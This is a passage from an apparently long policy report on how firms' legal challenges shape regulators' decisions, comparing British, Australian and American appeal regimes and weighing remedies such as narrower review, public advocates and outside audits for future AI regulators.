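The relationship also survived the suit. The government kept discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model during the dispute, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. That resembles Coglianese's finding that groups that sue the EPA keep working with it. But few suppliers make something the government wants as much, so a smaller developer could not count on the same treatment.

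### When each forecast would hold

Developers would influence regulators more than utilities and banks have if three conditions held together. The AI Office, or an American counterpart, would have to make binding decisions about each new model, so that a developer could benefit repeatedly from a reputation for suing. Key terms such as "serious incident" would have to stay vague enough to give every challenge a fair chance of success. And judges or officials would have to suspend developers' duties until their cases ended, so that a developer could retire a model before having to comply. A regulator with 36 enforcers would then have strong reasons to settle early or demand less of developers.

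The effect would be weaker for frontier developers than for utilities and banks if most duties only required developers to report facts, if orders applied while courts reviewed them, and if developers still needed the government's trust. It would also be weaker if rivals gained from enforcement, because the regulator would then hear from well-funded companies on both sides.

For the next year or two, the weaker forecast seems more likely for reporting and testing duties, which are a small burden on a developer compared with the publicity of a lawsuit. Developers would probably fight orders to share data, open their products to rivals or withdraw a model. Google has already gone to court over the first two kinds of order, and a developer whose best model was at stake would probably do the same. A regulator that expects this might keep its toughest orders for the clearest cases, which could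 be sensible caution or the beginning of capture. The first binding decisions under the AI Act will let researchers start testing these predictions.

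## How can regulators stay firm while firms keep the right to challenge?

A reform that discourages firms from bringing weak challenges will usually discourage some good ones too. Britain and Australia have both changed their rules on appeals with this problem in mind. Other remedies strengthen the regulator without changing the right to appeal.

### Narrowing the standard of review

In June 2013 the British government proposed to make judicial review the normal way to challenge a regulator's decision. Where wider appeals remained available, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills wanted Parliament to list the permitted grounds, such as a material error of fact or a prediction that no reasonable regulator would make. Its main concern was telecoms, where the Competition Appeal Tribunal decided appeals "on the merits".

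Narrower court review lowers a firm's chance of winning. If the court in the earlier worked example became half as likely to void a rule, the strictest rule the regulator could set without being sued would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71 for one firm and from 0.25 to about 0.35 for the other, an increase of roughly 40% in both cases. But firms would also lose some cases that would have corrected real mistakes.

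The department also expected faster cases. By its count, judicial reviews of merger and market decisions took four months on average, while merits appeals took 11. It estimated that appeals cost £21.8 million a year, of which businesses paid £16.9 million and regulators £3.4 million.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2013) disputed much of this in its response. It said the four-month cases were quick because it hears merger cases on a shortened timetable, and that other judicial reviews took 11 months, about as long as merits appeals. When a judicial review succeeds, the regulator normally has to decide again, which takes more time. The tribunal also said it examined only the errors that an appellant alleged, rather than retrying cases, and occasionally found serious ones, as in an appeal over Ofcom's decision on pay TV.

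The tribunal was defending its own powers, but other judges shared several of its worries. The Queen's Bench Division, the part of the High Court that heard most judicial reviews, warned that a list of grounds would lead to side disputes about what the list allowed. To decide whether an error was "material", a tribunal might have to go through much of the economic evidence before the main hearing. An unsound decision could also survive because its fault was not on the list. Fines were a further difficulty, because the European Court of Human Rights treats competition penalties as criminal in nature and expects a court to be able to reconsider the merits.

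Regulated firms objected that judicial review cannot test a regulator's economics or engineering. Frontier Economics added, in a 2016 report for the energy networks' trade body (*Options for enhancing the Australian Limited Merits Review regime*), that merits review protects the public against a captured regulator. It does so only if someone harmed by the capture can afford to appeal.

Michael Egan, John Tamblyn and George Yarrow (2013), the experts who had reviewed Australia's energy appeals the year before, objected instead that a court on judicial review looks mainly at how the regulator reached its decision. A cautious regulator will therefore spend its time covering every imaginable point, which may not improve the decision.

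In 2016 the government returned to the issue for telecoms alone, without making judicial review the general rule. The *Digital Economy Act 2017* then made the tribunal apply judicial review principles to appeals against most of Ofcom's decisions. According to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill* (2017), the consumer group Which? supported the change because it expected Ofcom to act with less fear of long and costly litigation.

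Ministers answered the objections by arguing that judicial review is flexible. EU law already required the tribunal to take the merits "duly" into account, and the government told the House of Lords that this would continue under the new test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill Debate* (2017). The change may therefore have been smaller than it sounded. Parliament has since gone further on network security, where the tribunal reviews Ofcom's decisions "without taking any special account of the merits of the case" under the current text of the *Communications Act 2003*.

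The effects of the 2017 change are unclear. The official impact assessment, DCMS's *Ofcom Appeals* (2016), put the measurable net benefit at zero. It warned that firms might temporarily bring extra cases to test the new rules, and suggested that £10 million to £40 million might move between telecoms companies. It also said the government would not review the policy afterwards.

Narrower review has limited use for AI rules, because American agencies and the European Commission already face judicial review rather than merits appeals for most of their orders. A country that sets up a new AI regulator could allow merits appeals against fines but only judicial review of urgent safety orders. The main danger is that judicial review is poor at catching factual mistakes, which a regulator is likely to make when it knows much less about a model than the developer does.

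### Putting the whole decision at risk

Egan and colleagues told the British government that firms appeal more often when the appeal body can examine less of a decision, the opposite of what the government had assumed. Australian ministers had limited what their tribunal could examine, which let firms cherry-pick the parts they challenged, and appeals had surged. In Britain, appeals against price controls were common only in telecoms, where the law also restricted the reviewers most. Water and rail companies, which had to accept a fresh look at the entire decision if they appealed, rarely did.

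Reviewing the whole decision can also improve accountability. Egan and colleagues pointed out that a regulator may lean the same way in dozens of small judgements, none of them a serious error, and that only reviewing them together will reveal the bias.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal had a less reassuring explanation for the lack of appeals in water and rail. Regulators, like companies, disliked the idea of another expert body reconsidering a decision from scratch, so both sides had a strong incentive to settle. A company could then win a concession by threatening to ask for a review. If that happened often, the low number of appeals hid how much the threat of review affected regulators' decisions, and a government that adopts this remedy should make regulators publish the reasons for their settlements.

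The remedy is hard on a firm with one sound complaint, because the firm must put everything else at risk to get that mistake corrected. A separate, quick procedure for obvious errors would help.

Under this remedy, an AI developer that appealed against an order to test its model could end up with a stricter order. EU judges can already increase a fine, but they do so too rarely to deter firms from appealing. Judges also couldn't design a better safety test, so full review would need a tribunal with its own engineers. A less demanding version would let the regulator respond to an appeal by asking the court to correct any mistakes that had favoured the developer.

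### Evidence and legal costs

In one British appeal, the parties produced more than 35,000 pages and 41 witnesses. New evidence gives an appellant a second chance, so the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills proposed limiting its use. The tribunal would admit new evidence only if the party had a good reason for producing it late, could not reasonably have given it to the regulator, and could show that it was important and that justice required admitting it.

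The department admitted it had no evidence of companies deliberately holding material back. The Competition Appeal Tribunal said it had never come across the practice and could already exclude late evidence or make the party pay for it. Both the tribunal and the Queen's Bench Division expected new rules to cause more arguments about which evidence to admit. They also stressed that a regulator is not a court, so an appeal is the first time an independent judge sees any of the evidence.

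Given Australia's experience with late filing, any ban on new evidence should come with a firm deadline for submitting material to the regulator. Frontier Economics suggested that opposing experts meet before the regulator decides, question each other and write a joint report on where they disagree. That would leave less to dispute on appeal without taking away anyone's rights.

For AI, a narrow rule might be enough. If a regulator asks a developer for its safety tests and the developer withholds them without a good reason, the developer should not be able to rely on them in court. The developer could still use results it obtained later.

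The British government also considered a one-sided rule on legal costs. A regulator would normally recover its costs if it won, and would pay the other side's costs only if it lost and had behaved unreasonably. The tribunal called this unfair and warned that it would discourage smaller firms from appealing. The government responded by allowing exceptions for appellants with few resources.

Judging by the earlier calculation, the rule would probably achieve little against rich companies. A frontier developer would hardly notice the regulator's legal bill, but the same bill could stop a start-up or a charity from going to court.

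### Settling a recurring question once

If every firm disputes the same point in its own case, a regulator can settle the point once for all of them. Frontier Economics proposed this in 2016 for the rate of return, the most common subject of Australian energy appeals. Under its plan, the regulator would adopt a binding method, and companies could appeal the method on the merits but not each later use of it. New Zealand already had a version of this system.

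Australian governments chose a stricter version in 2018, the year after merits review was abolished. The Australian Energy Regulator now sets the rate of return in an instrument that binds both the regulator and the networks for about four years. A network can still ask a court to review whether the instrument is lawful. Either the instrument or the end of merits review could have stopped the repeated appeals over the rate of return, so their effects are hard to separate.

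An ordinary ruling can also settle a recurring question. In 2016 the Australian tribunal rejected claims that the regulator had set the return to shareholders too low, a dispute worth more than A$2.4 billion to the networks involved. The Victorian networks had made much the same complaint, but they did not appeal on that point after the ruling.

A single decision for all firms has disadvantages. A mistake in it affects every firm until the next instrument, and much more money is at stake than in any of the disputes it replaces. Ten companies with £100 million each at stake have good reason to hire lawyers as if they had £1 billion at stake. But the regulator has only one contest to prepare for, and consumer groups can concentrate their small budgets on it.

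An AI regulator could use a binding instrument to define a reportable incident or specify how developers must test for a dangerous capability. Models change so quickly that four years would be far too long to keep the same testing method. The regulator could fix the definitions for several years and update the tests annually, though each update would give developers a new decision to challenge.

### Budgets, staff and advocates

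An agency can defend its rules more easily if it has a fund it can spend only on litigation. The regulator in the worked example backed down only because a lawsuit was too great a burden. A fund could change that if most of the burden is legal fees, but it can do little about embarrassment or lost staff time. The restriction matters as well as the amount, because officials who care little about a case would otherwise spend the money on something else.

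Australia's companies regulator, ASIC, has a special account for its largest enforcement cases. The account mainly pays for cases that ASIC brings, so it is poor evidence of how a fund would help a regulator defend its rules. A regulator with plenty of money for lawyers may defend decisions it ought to correct. It could reduce that risk by requiring someone who did not work on the decision to approve the spending.

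Technical staff help earlier, when the regulator is still establishing the facts. The American electricity data suggest that experienced commissioners and larger staffs make a difference, and a better-informed regulator should also make fewer mistakes for firms to appeal against. Improving the staff takes no rights away from firms. For an AI regulator, the main obstacle is pay, because it competes for staff with the companies it regulates.

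Public advocates address the imbalance between the parties. In the study of American consumer advocates, utilities had lower returns in states with an advocate. An AI advocate would need a budget, the right to appeal against lenient decisions, and access to the evidence, which is difficult to get because the important facts are often trade secrets.

The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills considered letting regulators set up "confidentiality rings", in which a few named people, often only lawyers, may read secret documents but may not pass them on. It had rival companies in mind, but the rings could also let an advocate's lawyers and engineers study a developer's test results. This would be only a partial solution, because the public could not see the results and would still have to trust the people who had.

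An advocate adds accountability but may add cases and delay. It would also have to decide whom to represent. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills, but people who use AI systems and people who fear them may want opposite things.

### Drafting rules that are harder to attack

When a statute defines a duty precisely, courts have less to interpret and regulators have less discretion to defend. The American car safety agency lost two of its cases because its test descriptions were imprecise, and AI developers could similarly argue that the term "serious incident" in the EU AI Act is imprecise.

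Precise wording also goes out of date quickly. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but developers may find ways to build dangerous models with less computation. The Act therefore lets the Commission change that threshold. This power keeps the law current, but it gives the Commission back some of the discretion that precise drafting was meant to remove.

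Court rulings can also give a vague word a clear meaning over time. The car safety agency did well in court with its power to order recalls for a "defect" because early rulings had clarified the term. An AI regulator might get similar rulings by starting with strong cases, although it would risk losing them.

Severable provisions limit what a regulator loses in a court defeat. Suppose a rule costs a developer £100 million, split equally across five parts, and each part has an independent 10% chance of being unlawful. If one unlawful part brings down the whole rule, the rule falls 41% of the time and a lawsuit is worth £41 million on average. If the court removes only the unlawful parts, a lawsuit is worth £10 million on average. A developer facing £20 million in legal costs would sue in the first case but not in the second.

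Severability would not have saved the SEC's private fund rules, because the court found that the agency had no power to make any of them. It can also leave a rule that nobody would have chosen. If a judge strikes an exemption for small developers, for example, the remaining duties may fall on firms the legislature meant to spare.

### Publishing the reasons for a retreat

When an agency drops a provision because its lawyers are worried, the public usually sees only that the provision is gone. The agency could list the important changes between the draft and the final rule, and say whether it made each one because of new evidence, a change of policy or legal risk.

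A 1993 presidential order required American agencies to do something similar. They had to identify the substantive changes between the draft they sent to the White House and the final version, and say which ones the White House had asked for. They did not have to say whether they had made a change for fear of a lawsuit.

An agency can disclose why it dropped a provision without taking away any of a firm's rights, but the explanation may help challengers by exposing a weakness in the provisions that remain, even though nobody can sue over the dropped one. A member of California's privacy board feared that her colleagues were helping challengers when they discussed legal risk in public. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons after the deadline for lawsuits has passed, and by naming the type of legal risk without releasing its lawyers' advice.

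Officials might also describe a retreat made under legal pressure as a change of policy, so an outside auditor or a legislative committee could check a sample of the explanations in confidence. For an AI rule, the list should include changes to definitions, since a few words can determine which models the rule covers.

### Would outside audits settle the facts?

Illinois's 2026 law on frontier AI requires outside audits of developers. An audit could reduce the knowledge gap between the developer and the state and give them a common set of facts before any dispute begins. Whether audits prevent disputes depends on what the auditor has to decide.

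An auditor with access to the records can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, which version of the model it tested and whether it reported the results accurately. These questions have fairly clear answers, so the developer will find it hard to dispute the auditor's findings in court. A regulator can also use the findings without repeating all the work.

Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires judgement. If the law is vague about how much risk is acceptable, the auditor has to interpret it, and the developer can attack the auditor's method, expertise or independence. The developer may also use a favourable audit as its best evidence against a stricter regulator.

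Auditors could also face pressure to be lenient. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor will complain about harsh findings, and the auditor will want to be hired again. Leaver's model of regulators who avoid criticism applies to these auditors as well. There is also an extra problem, because if an auditor softens a report before publication, a court has nothing to review.

Audits are therefore more likely to reduce disputes over what a developer did than disputes over whether that was safe. They would help most if the state appointed the auditor, or at least approved the choice, and received the raw results as well as the conclusions. The regulator should still make the final decision. Otherwise a private company would exercise public power, and a developer might have no clear way to challenge the result.

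### Ranking the remedies

The table lists the remedies from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence that it works | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded public advocates | One-sided pressure on the regulator | Fairly strong, from comparisons between American states and over time | More cases, and some members of the public may gain at others' expense |
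| Experienced and technical staff | The knowledge gap | Moderate, from decisions in 48 American states | Salaries |
| Review of the whole decision | The firm's ability to choose only the points that hurt it | Moderate, from differences between industries | Deters narrow but sound complaints, and may encourage private settlements |
| One binding answer to a recurring question | Repeated disputes | Limited, because Australia abolished merits review just before | One mistake affects every firm |
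| Judicial review instead of merits review | The chance of winning | Limited, because nobody has measured the results well | More factual mistakes survive |
| Limits on new evidence, and costs rules | The second chance and the price of losing | Weak | Side disputes, and fewer challenges from poorer parties |
| Litigation funds | The regulator's burden in a lawsuit | Mostly theoretical | Regulators may defend bad decisions |
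| Precise and severable drafting | The number and value of legal weaknesses | Individual cases and theory | Rules go out of date or survive in an odd form |
| Outside audits | Disputes over facts | Untested for this purpose | Pressure moves to the auditor |
| Disclosure of legal risk | Hidden retreats | Untested for this purpose | Challengers learn where a rule is weak |

The best evidence comes from electricity prices, and it may not transfer well to AI, where companies are harder to compare. A government could reasonably start with untested remedies that are cheap and easy to reverse. Disclosure of legal risk is a good candidate, because it would also give researchers the records they need to find out how often regulators retreat.
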